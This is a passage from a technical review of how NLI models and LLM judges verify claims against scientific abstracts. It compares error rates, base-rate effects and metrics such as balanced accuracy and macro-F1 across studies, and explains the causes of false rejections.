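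Base rates vary this much in practice. In the datasets that Godbole and Jia used, human annotators marked 4% of one older model's news summaries as unsupported, compared with 83% of a set of claims from ChatGPT. On the ChatGPT claims, a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model wrongly rejected 35% of the supported claims. Its error rates still imply that about 92% of its rejections were right, because so few of the claims were supported, but that only about 59% of its acceptances were right. The usual advice to trust "entailed" more than "non-entailed" would have been wrong for this dataset. That advice applies when most claims are supported, as one would hope when an LLM summarises an abstract.

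### How far the formula can be trusted

Huang and colleagues could test the formula because they had an official list of announcements to compare with their program's detections. Besides the Federal Reserve dates, they ran the program on the first Friday of each month, where 82% of the dates had a real announcement, and on a wider range of business days, where 10.5% did. Its precision was 91% on the Fridays and 18.3% on the wider range. The formula predicted 17.7% for the wider range, whereas averaging the precision on the two easier sets would have predicted 95.5%.

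That prediction used the program's actual recall on the third set. The program had found 90% of the real announcements on the Federal Reserve dates but only about two-thirds of those in the wider range. Recall can therefore change between datasets too, although the formula has no term for this. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on medical tests, these rates stay constant only if the patient's true status is the only thing that affects the result.

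This is a strong assumption for a verifier, since some claims are harder to judge than others. Goo and colleagues chose a threshold that caught 90% of claims paired with irrelevant passages from the same paper. It caught only 37% of claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported by passages on the right topic. A user who takes *U* from an easy test will overestimate the precision of both labels.

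Recalls are more useful to publish than precisions. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that one can estimate precision on a new dataset from the old recalls and that dataset's mix of classes, provided the claims are otherwise similar. One can't work out the new recalls from the old precisions.

### Why balanced accuracy and macro-F1 are not enough

Researchers often want a single number to rank verifiers by. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, is useful for this because it doesn't depend on the base rate. The verifier in the worked example scores 82.5% on both batches. A program that accepts every claim or rejects every claim scores 50%.

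Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that balanced accuracy is the best single measure for choosing an LLM judge if the aim is to compare how often different models misbehave. Their argument is based on Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that equals the sum of the two recalls minus 1. The measured difference between two models is the real difference multiplied by J. The example verifier has a J of 0.65, so if one LLM's real rate of unsupported claims were 10 points higher than another's, the measured rates would differ by 6.5 points. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for ordinary accuracy.

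But an average of two recalls can't show which one is low. Consider two invented verifiers with a balanced accuracy of 80%. The lenient one accepts 90% of supported claims and catches 70% of unsupported ones. The strict one accepts 70% and catches 90%. In a batch of 960 supported and 40 unsupported claims, they would do the following:

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 96 | 288 |
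| False acceptances | 12 | 4 |
| Precision of "non-entailed" | 28 of 124 (22.6%) | 36 of 324 (11.1%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The strict verifier stops eight more unsupported claims but wrongly rejects 192 more supported ones. That might be acceptable if a person reviews all the rejected claims, but much less so if the software deletes them.

Godbole and Jia found pairs of models that had similar balanced accuracy but made different errors. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck accepted about 53% of the supported claims and rejected about 68% of the unsupported ones.

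On a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller MiniCheck model both had a balanced accuracy close to 69%, but GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 4% of the supported claims, while the small model rejected 25%. Human annotators marked about a fifth of all the claims as unsupported, compared with around 11% for GPT-4 Turbo and 32% for the small model. These error rates imply that about 73% of GPT-4 Turbo's rejections were correct, compared with 38% of the small model's.

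Macro-F1, usually the average of the two labels' F1 scores, has a similar weakness. For "non-entailed", the F1 formula simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × correct rejections / (2 × correct rejections + false rejections + false acceptances)

The F1 score for each label counts the two kinds of error only as a sum, so, as Opitz points out, it doesn't depend on how the label's errors divide between them. With 500 claims of each class, the lenient and strict verifiers both have a macro-F1 of 0.80, although the lenient one makes 50 false rejections and the strict one makes 150.

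Unlike balanced accuracy, macro-F1 changes with the base rate, so a different base rate can reverse the ranking of two models. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 LLM responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B had the higher macro-F1, at 0.71 to A's 0.68. If half the responses had been violations, A would have scored higher with the same error rates, at 0.81 to B's 0.74.

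Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because it has higher balanced accuracy. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but it isn't enough to decide which judge a reviewer should use. A found 16 more violations than B but raised 64 more false alarms, which means four unnecessary reviews for each extra violation found. They acknowledge that one number isn't enough for some applications, and recommend also looking at the error rates for each class.

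One option is to report the direction of the errors separately. Habibzadeh (2026) proposes this for medical tests in *Beyond accuracy*, using two hypothetical tests with the same Youden's J. When 20% of people have the disease, one test makes 170 errors per 1,000 people and the other makes 80. Habibzadeh would report the number of people tested per error and the difference between the false positive and false negative shares. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studies how well models verify answers to questions about medical images, reports a measure of direction alongside balanced accuracy.

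Publishing the four counts is simpler for a verifier with only two labels. Readers can calculate both recalls from them, then put their own base rate into the formula to estimate how many rejections are right.

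## What tests on scientific abstracts have measured

In July 2026, Goo and colleagues reported how often five verifiers wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted claims from SciFact. An NLI model accepted only a quarter of the supported claims. Other tests found far fewer false rejections, and in some of them false acceptances were the bigger problem. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers built each test and how they turned scores into labels.

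### Five verifiers on SciFact

Goo and colleagues used 208 SciFact claims, each paired with a source text. The text supports the claim in 137 pairs and refutes it in the other 71, so the test omits claims that the text neither supports nor refutes. The NLI model was a version of DeBERTa that its developer had fine-tuned on five general sentence-pair datasets. The other verifiers were GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024; RAGAS, an open-source tool that uses an LLM to score answers against their sources; the judge from OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from the scientific literature; and a 3-billion-parameter version of AttrScore.

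The percentages below are theirs, and the counts follow from them.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | False rejections | False acceptances | Precision of "non-entailed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 90% | 54% | 14 | 33 | 38 of 52 (73%) |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% | 69 | 6 | 65 of 134 (49%) |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 74 | 6 | 65 of 139 (47%) |
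| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 96 | 3 | 68 of 164 (41%) |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% | 103 | 2 | 69 of 172 (40%) |

Four of the five verifiers were wrong more often than right when they rejected one of these claims, even though about a third of the claims were unsupported, which should make rejections fairly reliable. But 34 of the 36 claims that DeBERTa labeled "entailed" were supported.

Despite its low recall, DeBERTa ranked supported claims above unsupported ones about as well as AttrScore and GPT-4o did. Goo and colleagues calculated each model's ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5. DeBERTa reached 0.90, AttrScore 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.87, with overlapping margins of error. DeBERTa's recall was low because most of the supported claims scored below its threshold. A lower threshold would have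 removed many of its false rejections but added some false acceptances.

The wording of the prompt had a similar effect for AttrScore. Goo and colleagues tried two prompts on the 208 pairs and kept the one that accepted more supported claims. They then ran both on 802 other SciFact pairs. The chosen prompt accepted 94% of the supported claims and caught 48% of the unsupported ones, while the other accepted 87% and caught 72%. On the original 208 pairs, that second prompt had accepted only 66% of the supported claims. The gap of about 20 points between two samples of the same dataset, with the same model and prompt, is more than chance would explain.

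### The same verifiers on LLM-written answers

Goo and colleagues then ran the five verifiers on four open-weight LLMs' answers to questions about the scientific literature. The LLMs used a plain prompt, OpenScholar's method, or the method of PaperQA2, another literature assistant. Across these conditions, the verifiers flagged from about 3% to about 18% of citations as unsupported. On the same answers, the strictest verifier flagged citations at three to six times the rate of the most lenient one.

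Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the true rate is unknown. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the difference to false rejections, citing DeBERTa's 25% recall on SciFact. But its recall on these answers must have been much higher, because at 25% it would have flagged about three quarters of the citations even if all of them were supported. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, it flagged a much smaller share.

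| Verifier | Expected flags if all 300 were supported and recall matched SciFact | Actual flags |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | about 31 (10%) | 13 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | about 162 (54%) | 20 (7%) |
| DeBERTa | about 226 (75%) | 53 (18%) |

If nearly all the citations were supported, DeBERTa accepted roughly 80% or more of them. The SciFact result therefore shows which verifiers are strict, but not how many supported claims they will reject in an LLM's answers.

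The most likely explanation is wording, because an LLM, unlike SciFact's annotators, has the source text in its prompt and tends to reuse its terms. Passage length may also matter. Goo and colleagues split each passage into overlapping windows of 600 characters and counted a citation as supported if any window supported it, so a longer passage gives a claim more chances to pass. They warn that checking only the start of each passage makes the rate of citations counted as unsupported several times higher.

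The verifiers also flagged different sentences. Goo and colleagues measured agreement separately for flagged and supported sentences. Agreement on flags is twice the number of sentences both verifiers flagged, divided by their combined number of flags. DeBERTa flagged 53 sentences and GPT-4o flagged 20, with 11 in common, so their agreement was 22/73, or 0.30. Across the three pairs of verifiers, agreement was 0.27 to 0.30 for flagged sentences and 0.90 to 0.96 for supported ones.

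The second range, for agreement on supported sentences, is high largely because each verifier accepted most of the sentences. If each verifier had flagged as many sentences as it did, but at random, they would still have agreed at 0.87 to 0.94 on supported sentences, but only at 0.05 to 0.10 on flags. Relative to chance, they agreed more about what to flag than about what to accept. Even so, switching verifiers would give a reviewer a mostly different list of citations to check.

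Differences in strictness explain only part of this. DeBERTa flagged nine of the 13 sentences that AttrScore flagged, plus 44 others, which is roughly what one would expect from a stricter version of the same judgement. GPT-4o also flagged more sentences than AttrScore, but it accepted eight of those 13, a disagreement that changing a threshold wouldn't resolve.

### An NLI model that almost never answers "neutral"

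In November 2026, Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested a smaller DeBERTa model on 2,035 claims from SciFact and CliniFact. It accepted many more of the supported claims, but also many unsupported ones.

*A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) describes CliniFact, a set of claims built from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials. A program wrote each claim by filling in a template with a trial's treatment, comparator, outcome and type of statistical test. Few LLMs would write a sentence like the claim that begins "Cilostazol is Non-Inferior or Equivalent to Aspirin in terms of" and continues with the registry's description of the outcome.

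The program also assigned the labels. It counted an abstract as evidence for the claim if the people who registered the trial had linked it as reporting the results and a p-value for the outcome was below 0.05. It used the label "not enough information" if they had linked the abstract as background reading. Reviewers who checked the 394 test claims by hand agreed with the program on 80% of them. The other 1,576 claims kept their automatic labels, so perhaps a fifth of those are wrong.

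Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left out the CliniFact claims with inconclusive results and the SciFact claims without evidence. That left 858 supported claims from both datasets, 152 contradicted claims from SciFact only, and 1,025 "Not Enough Evidence" claims from CliniFact only. Any difference between the contradicted and "Not Enough Evidence" claims could therefore come from the datasets instead of the labels.

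For each claim, they retrieved the five most relevant sentences of the source, and the NLI model scored them one at a time. Let *Rᵢ* be the relevance of sentence *i*, and let *eᵢ* and *cᵢ* be its entailment and contradiction probabilities. The score for support is:

P(support) = Σ *Rᵢeᵢ* / (Σ *Rᵢeᵢ* + Σ *Rᵢcᵢ*)

P(contradict) is 1 minus P(support). The system labels a claim "Support" if P(support) is at least 0.52 and "Contradict" if P(contradict) is at least 0.52, so "Not Enough Evidence" is possible only if P(support) is between 0.48 and 0.52.

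The formula leaves out the neutral probability so that irrelevant sentences don't outweigh the one that supports the claim. But this causes an error when all five sentences are irrelevant. Suppose each has a neutral probability of 0.97, an entailment probability of 0.018 and a contradiction probability of 0.012. P(support) is then 0.018/0.030, or 0.60, and the system labels the claim "Support" even though no sentence supports it.

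The researchers had chosen this rule because it worked best on 166 SciFact claims, with an F1 of 0.72 compared with 0.65 for taking the highest scores. All 166 claims were either supported or contradicted, so "Not Enough Evidence" was never the right answer and the researchers couldn't see this problem.

In the full test, the model correctly labelled 47 of the 1,025 "Not Enough Evidence" claims, a recall of 0.05. It labelled 447 of them "Support" and 531 "Contradict". In 61.5% of these errors, more than 90% of the relevance-weighted probability was on the neutral label.

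The result looks less extreme with two labels, because the 531 "Contradict" verdicts then also count as correct rejections. The model rejected 578 of the 1,025 claims (56%), which is still little better than chance. The table shows the same calculation for the whole test, including three small LLMs that read the same five sentences together.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
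|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa without the neutral score | 68% | about 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 80% |

DeBERTa was right in about 56% of its acceptances and about 72% of its rejections, so "non-entailed" was its more reliable label. The LLMs erred in different directions. Qwen3 rejected more than a third of the supported claims but accepted only 37 of the 1,177 unsupported ones, while Mistral accepted 236 of the unsupported claims.

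The published accuracies imply that this DeBERTa model accepted about 67% of the supported SciFact claims, compared with 25% for the larger one tested by Goo and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in fine-tuning data, choice of sentences and sample. But much of the gap probably comes from this model's acceptance rule, which ignores neutral scores and so accepts many claims for which "neutral" has the highest score.

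Prompt and answer format may matter just as much for LLMs. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to judge CliniFact claims against whole abstracts, it was right 32% of the time. The slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B was right at least 79% of the time on the CliniFact claims in the later study. That study excluded inconclusive claims, but these made up only about 14% of the earlier test set. The earlier study compared the probabilities of three single-word answers, while the later one had the LLM write out its verdict.

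### Requiring two verifiers to agree

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues found that combining the NLI model with an LLM lowered accuracy for all three LLMs, although they had expected it to reduce errors. Their rule kept a verdict only if both models gave it, and labelled every other claim "Not Enough Evidence".

| LLM combined with DeBERTa | Wrong LLM verdicts corrected | Right LLM verdicts overturned |
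|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 145 |
| Mistral 7B | 77 | 178 |

Because the rule accepts a claim only when both models label it "Support", it can add to the LLM's rejections but can't reverse them. With Qwen3, it reduced the share of supported claims accepted from 63% to 49%, a loss of about 120 claims, and stopped only about ten more unsupported ones. Mistral benefited more because it had accepted more unsupported claims. The rule stopped about 120 of those, but it also rejected about 170 more supported claims.

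When the NLI model DeBERTa and the LLM Qwen3 gave the same verdict, that verdict was right 91% of the time, but they agreed on only 31% of the claims. When DeBERTa and an LLM disagreed, the LLM was right in 76% to 78% of cases and DeBERTa in 12% to 14%, depending on the LLM. In those cases, keeping the LLM's verdict would therefore have been better than rejecting the claim.

### The SciHal competition

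The claims in these tests came from people or a template. For SciHal, a 2025 competition, the organisers, Li and colleagues, instead took claims from Scopus AI's answers. They started with more than 50,000 questions from real users and kept about 500, covering medicine, engineering, computer science, environmental science and biology. Scopus AI answered each one using up to 20 abstracts.

Li and colleagues report that an LLM altered 65% of the claims, while two of the competing teams give the figure as 75% in their papers. The LLM therefore left either 35% or 25% of the claims unaltered. Experts later judged that the abstracts supported 39% of all the claims, so they must have considered some of the altered claims supported.

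The competition was hard because the test set contains only disputed claims. An expert and the organisers' LLM checker first labelled every claim. When they disagreed, a second expert also labelled the claim and a third made the final decision. Either the first expert or the LLM got each disputed claim wrong, so the test is likely to be especially difficult for LLMs that make similar mistakes. Scores on it are weak evidence of how verifiers perform on ordinary claims.

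The competition used three labels (entailment, contradiction and unverifiable) and ranked teams by weighted F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores weighted by how often each label occurs. The best team scored 0.62. In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) compare their approaches on half of the test data.

| Approach | Weighted F1 |
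|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted to split each claim first | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.49 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on undisputed claims | 0.50 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on disputed claims | 0.57 |
| Three fine-tuned encoders, majority vote | 0.60 |

The LLMs in this comparison often rejected claims that the abstracts supported only by implication, because they had been prompted to rely on explicit statements. Splitting claims made this worse, since the LLM would reject a claim over one unsupported detail when the experts had accepted the claim as a whole. Fine-tuned models could learn the experts' habits, including inconsistent ones, from the training data. Prompting did better elsewhere, where a team that relied on prompted LLMs came fourth with 0.58.

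In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) give the best breakdown of errors. They fine-tuned the same DeBERTa model that Goo and colleagues had used without further training, and tested it on 360 claims held back from the training data.

| Experts' label | Claims | Labelled correctly | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 134 | 106 (79%) | 15 labelled "contradiction" |
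| Contradiction | 137 | 113 (82%) | 17 labelled "entailment" |
| Unverifiable | 89 | 53 (60%) | 29 labelled "entailment" |

With the last two labels merged, the model made 28 false rejections and 46 false acceptances. About 87% of its rejections were correct, compared with 70% of its acceptances. Fine-tuning had turned a very strict type of model into one that accepted about four in five supported claims and rejected about four in five unsupported ones. These figures overstate its accuracy on disputed claims, because the 360 claims included undisputed ones. The model's weighted F1 was 0.75 on these claims and 0.58 on the competition's public leaderboard.

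Galimzianova and colleagues give an example of each error. The model accepted a claim that all water sources probably contain harmful levels of antibiotics, although the abstracts covered only engineered water systems. It labeled another claim unverifiable, although the experts judged that the abstracts supported it. That claim was about using a statistical model to find the conditions that yield the most antioxidant activity.

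Disagreement among the experts limits how meaningful any of these scores can be. On the disputed claims, combining the labels "contradiction" and "unverifiable" raises agreement between the first two experts only from 55% to 65%. Of the 1,226 claims the first expert considered supported, the second rejected 522.

### Trial summaries and full papers

Two other studies from 2026 tested NLI models on related texts, though not on abstracts. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small DeBERTa model compared every sentence of the 1,800 summaries with the trial's registry record. The mean entailment probability for each LLM was between 0.16 and 0.25. If these scores are accurate, the summaries had little support in the records.

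One person also rated 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). Unsupported claims were the most common problem, with a mean rating of 1.55. The NLI score had almost no correlation with the ratings for unsupported claims (r = −0.058, p = 0.686), but the sample is too small to rule out a modest correlation in either direction (95% interval about −0.33 to 0.22). It had a weak positive correlation with the overall ratings (0.30).

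Williams suggests that a plausible invented statement can get a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. Averaging the sentence scores may also contribute, since one invented sentence has little effect on a summary's score, and the other sentences' scores vary with how closely they follow the record's wording. Registry records also consist largely of separate fields, while NLI models train on prose.

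The annotator rated whole summaries, not individual claims, so the study doesn't show whether false rejections or false acceptances were more common. It does show that a low average score is poor evidence of invented content. When Williams added related abstracts to the LLMs' prompts, mean entailment rose by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, the increase was statistically significant, but it doesn't establish that the new summaries had fewer unsupported claims.

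Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured false rejections more directly in *Peerify* (2026). They built a system that checks peer reviewers' statements against the paper under review. As a control, they had an LLM extract 500 claims from the papers themselves. The papers should support all of these claims, so any other label counts as a false rejection.

They gave three NLI models the three most relevant passages for each claim and tried four ways of finding the passages.

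| Verifier | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 7% |
| DeBERTa | 18% to 29% |
| BART | 37% to 51% |
| Best LLM (o4-mini) | 82% to 90% |

Some of the NLI models' rejections were correct for the text they received. Even with ten passages, the search failed to find the section that a claim came from in about half of the cases. The LLMs received ten passages, but the NLI models received only three. Three passages contain about 400 words on average, which is close to the NLI models' limit of 512 tokens, so the software probably cut some of them short. When the researchers gave o4-mini the correct section, it accepted 98.8% of the claims, so very few of the claims can have been faulty.

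All 500 claims in this control should be supported, so it favours lenient verifiers. With one search method, the small LLM Qwen2.5-7B accepted 84% of the claims and GPT-5-mini accepted 80%. On reviewers' statements, which the papers often didn't support, Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct label from four options 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5-mini.

### How much the test set-up matters

The tests look more alike if one merges their labels into two and applies the same base rate. The last column of this table uses the formula for the precision of "non-entailed", assuming that 4% of claims are unsupported. The table includes BioBERT, an encoder trained on biomedical text, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on CliniFact.

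| Verifier and test | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Precision of "non-entailed" in the test | Precision if 4% were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, SciFact | 25% | 97% | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, SciFact | 46% | 92% | 47% | 7% |
| AttrScore, SciFact | 90% | 54% | 73% | 18% |
| DeBERTa without neutral, SciFact and CliniFact | 68% | 61% | 72% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B, SciFact and CliniFact | 63% | 97% | 78% | 10% |
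| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, SciHal | 79% | 80% | 87% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned BioBERT, CliniFact | 88% | 87% | 95% | 23% |

False rejection was clearly the main error for DeBERTa and GPT-4o on SciFact, for Qwen3, and for the NLI models on claims from full papers. False acceptance was the main error for AttrScore, for DeBERTa without the neutral score and, by a small margin, for the fine-tuned DeBERTa in SciHal. DeBERTa models appear in both groups, so error rates depend on the threshold, training and rule for combining scores as well as the model.

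Test results also depend on the choice of unsupported claims. In the SciFact test, the source text contradicts every unsupported claim, and a strict verifier rejects nearly all of them. In CliniFact, many unsupported claims are paired with an abstract that reports no results for the trial in question. A fine-tuned model could do well on these by learning to recognise such abstracts, without comparing the details of the claim with the text. Neither kind of claim closely resembles a summary that is accurate except for one overstated finding.

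The last column probably overstates how many rejections would be wrong in an LLM's answers, because the verifiers accepted far more of those than expected from their SciFact results. The 300 cited sentences give a more realistic estimate. If 4% of them were unsupported, there would be 12 errors. DeBERTa flagged 53 sentences, so even if it caught all 12 errors, the other 41 flags (77%) would be wrong.

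## Why verifiers reject claims that the abstract supports

A verifier may reject a supported claim because the claim uses different words from the abstract, because the evidence is in several sentences, or because a reader needs background knowledge or arithmetic to see the connection. Sometimes the software has left out text that the verifier needed, and some LLM judges lean towards answering "no". Other rejections are correct because the abstract doesn't support the claim, even though the claim is true or the full paper supports it.

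These causes often overlap. The claim that rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies shares only the word "rapamycin" with the abstract's sentence about Drosophila, and matching the two also requires knowing that Drosophila are fruit flies. Either difficulty could explain why a verifier wrongly rejects the claim, so researchers can rarely say what share of false rejections is due to each cause.

### Different wording

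Suppose an abstract says, "Daily zinc supplementation reduced the duration of the common cold by half." An LLM could write the supported claim "People who took zinc every day got over their colds in half the time." It could also write the unsupported claim "Daily zinc supplementation reduced the severity of the common cold by half," which looks much more like the abstract because only one word is different.

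Godbole and Jia tested whether this kind of resemblance affects verdicts. They measured it with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's word pairs that also occur in the source:

ROUGE-2 precision = the claim's word pairs that occur in the source / all the claim's word pairs

A word pair is two neighbouring words, such as "common cold". The supported zinc claim has 13 pairs, none of which is in the abstract's sentence, so it scores 0. The unsupported claim has 11 pairs, and nine of them are in the sentence, so it scores 0.82.

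One study grouped the datasets in the LLM-AggreFact benchmark into five types of task, such as summaries and long answers to questions. Within each type, it sorted the claims into five groups by ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the source, and calculated how often each verifier was right about the supported and the unsupported claims. All five verifiers accepted fewer of the supported claims when this overlap was low and caught fewer of the unsupported claims when it was high. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap.

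Lowering the threshold is therefore a poor remedy. It would let through more paraphrases, but also more claims that copy the source and change one important word, because those claims already tend to get high scores.

Wording may not be the only reason for the correlation in this analysis. Claims that share few word pairs with the source may also require more inference, which would make them harder to check however they were worded. But Godbole and Jia cite experiments by Ramprasad and Wallace, who found that edits can "game" automatic checkers without changing a claim's meaning. This suggests that wording has some effect of its own.

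Claims in plain language are especially at risk of being wrongly rejected because they are written to avoid the abstract's vocabulary. *Know Your Audience* (2024) describes a study that generated research summaries at several levels of complexity. Two automatic factuality scores favoured wording close to the original, so the simpler summaries scored lower. The researchers decided not to use any automatic factuality score to select summaries. Using such a score to choose between two prompts could favour the one that copies more, even if both produced equally accurate summaries.

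### Missing context

An abstract might say: "Metformin is a common treatment for type 2 diabetes. In this trial, it did not slow cognitive decline." If the verifier gets only the second sentence, it will probably reject the claim "Metformin did not slow cognitive decline", just as the NLI model rejected the claim about Plankalkül.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured how much the missing text matters. They randomly chose 80 claims, 20 from each of four systems that extract claims from a chatbot's answers. They labeled by hand whether the text entailed each claim, then compared their labels with those of two verifiers, RoBERTa, an NLI model fine-tuned on four general datasets, and GPT-4o with a prompt they had written.

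| Verifier | Premise | Disagreements with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model | Only the sentence that the claim came from | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| NLI model | The sentence, the text around it and the user's question | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| GPT-4o | The sentence, the text around it and the user's question | 5 of 80 (6%) |

The first two rows use the same model, so the difference between them comes from the premise. Most of the 32 disagreements must have been false rejections, because GPT-4o labelled between 89% and 99% of each system's claims as entailed in the full set of about 70,000. If the sample was typical, only about four of the 80 claims were unsupported, so at least 28 of the disagreements were about supported claims.

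More context didn't resolve every disagreement. The longer premise often exceeded the NLI model's 512-token limit, so the software cut some of it off. The model also performed poorly on complex claims that drew on several parts of the text. The 12 remaining disagreements therefore probably include both claims whose evidence was missing from the premise and claims that the model misclassified even though the premise contained the evidence.

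Two of GPT-4o's five errors were false rejections. In both, the claim combined details from different parts of the text, and GPT-4o rejected it because the source sentence alone did not contain them all. The other three errors were false acceptances, including the claim about NASA's Curiosity rover.

With only 80 claims, the evidence that adding context helps is stronger than the evidence that GPT-4o outperforms the NLI model. The 95% intervals for the last two rows overlap, at roughly 9% to 24% and 3% to 14%.

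Giving the verifier the whole abstract usually avoids this type of false rejection.

### Evidence in several places

An abstract might state that 120 patients received a new drug and, three sentences later, that 30 patients in the drug group relapsed. Together, these sentences support the claim "A quarter of the patients who took the drug relapsed", but neither does so alone.

Godbole and Jia studied this problem with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model, which can read long documents. They first gave it each document whole, then split the documents into chunks of about 500 tokens and used the highest score that any chunk received. On documents of more than 500 words, the share of claims that the model labelled as supported was on average about 6 percentage points lower with chunks than with whole documents.

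The next table gives the error rates for the whole benchmark and for four of its datasets, including documents too short to split.

| Dataset | False rejections, whole document | False rejections, chunks | False acceptances, whole document | False acceptances, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all datasets | 16.0% | 20.5% | 30.6% | 27.7% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite) | 15.7% | 35.7% | 13.7% | 9.8% |
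| TofuEval-MediaSum (dialogue summaries) | 8.4% | 16.2% | 47.5% | 39.8% |
| RAGTruth-Yelp (texts written from data) | 19.2% | 27.9% | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| Reveal (LLM answers) | 6.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

On WiCE, splitting more than doubled the rate of false rejections. Across the benchmark, false rejections rose by more than a quarter. Average balanced accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9% because the model also accepted fewer unsupported claims.

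To check that scattered evidence was responsible, they calculated a second measure for each claim, which they call R2-diff:

R2-diff = ROUGE-2 precision for the whole document − the highest ROUGE-2 precision for any one chunk

Suppose six of a claim's ten word pairs occur somewhere in the document, but the chunk with the most matches contains only four. R2-diff is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A positive value means the claim's wording comes from more than one chunk, so its evidence may also be spread across chunks.

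When R2-diff was positive, splitting the document changed the verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" for more than 10% of claims on eight of 11 datasets. The opposite change stayed below 5%. When R2-diff was zero, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed on nine of the 11 datasets. So the additional rejections were concentrated among the claims that splitting should affect. But R2-diff can miss some of these claims because it counts only exact word pairs. It would be zero for a complete paraphrase, even if the evidence came from opposite ends of the document.

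This loss occurs when a system compares the claim with one sentence at a time, as in the example of the nurses and the amber glasses, but not when a verifier reads the whole abstract. R2-diff takes little computation, so users of a sentence-by-sentence system could calculate it for rejected claims and recheck those with a positive value against the whole abstract.

A model can read the full text and fail to combine the facts correctly. On WiCE, the same model still rejected about one in six supported claims when it had the whole document. The claim about relapses also requires a division, so a verifier could find both sentences and still fail to recognize 30 out of 120 as "a quarter".

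### Background knowledge, abbreviations and numbers

Suppose an abstract reports that a programme reduced MIs, with a relative risk of 0.80, and an LLM writes that the programme reduced the risk of heart attacks by a fifth. A doctor would automatically read MI (myocardial infarction) as a heart attack and a relative risk of 0.80 as a 20% reduction, or a fifth. A verifier has to make the same connections to accept the claim.

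Test results rarely separate these rejections from other errors, so we have less evidence about them than about rejections caused by wording or splitting. For example, the LLMs that rejected implied claims in the SciHal competition may have been following their prompts rather than lacking knowledge. Someone who wants a verifier to accept claims like the one about heart attacks should say in the prompt that synonyms, standard abbreviations and simple calculations are allowed.

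Rounding can cause rejections even when no medical knowledge is involved. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had the LLM Qwen3 write claims from OECD economic and social statistics. Two LLM judges, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 itself, then compared each claim with the figures behind it and marked some claims as false because of minor rounding. Since Qwen3 both wrote and judged the claims, it could have rejected claims because of rounding it had done itself.

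The statistics came from tables, but abstracts create the same difficulty. If an abstract reports a fall in blood pressure of 9.8 mm Hg, most readers would accept "about 10 mm Hg". They would also accept "500 mg" for a dose given as 0.5 g. A rule that only checks whether the claim's numbers appear in the source would reject both. When GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers rejected a claim, it was wrong nearly four times in five.

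However, some small changes to numbers matter. Rounding a relative risk of 0.96 to 1 removes the effect. If 10 in every 100 people would have had a heart attack without the programme, a 20% reduction in relative risk means that two fewer people in 100 had one, not 20. A verifier that ignored every numerical difference would miss these errors, so verifiers need to do the calculation.

### LLM judges that lean towards "no"

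Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, tested whether LLMs reject true statements more readily than they accept false ones. They took 2,290 yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, each with a text containing relevant facts. For every question, they wrote one statement that the answer was "yes" and another that it was "no". The LLM had to classify each statement as true or false according to the text.

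Judging either statement takes the same knowledge, so a model with no bias toward either answer should make about as many mistakes on true statements as on false ones. All three LLMs made more on the true ones.

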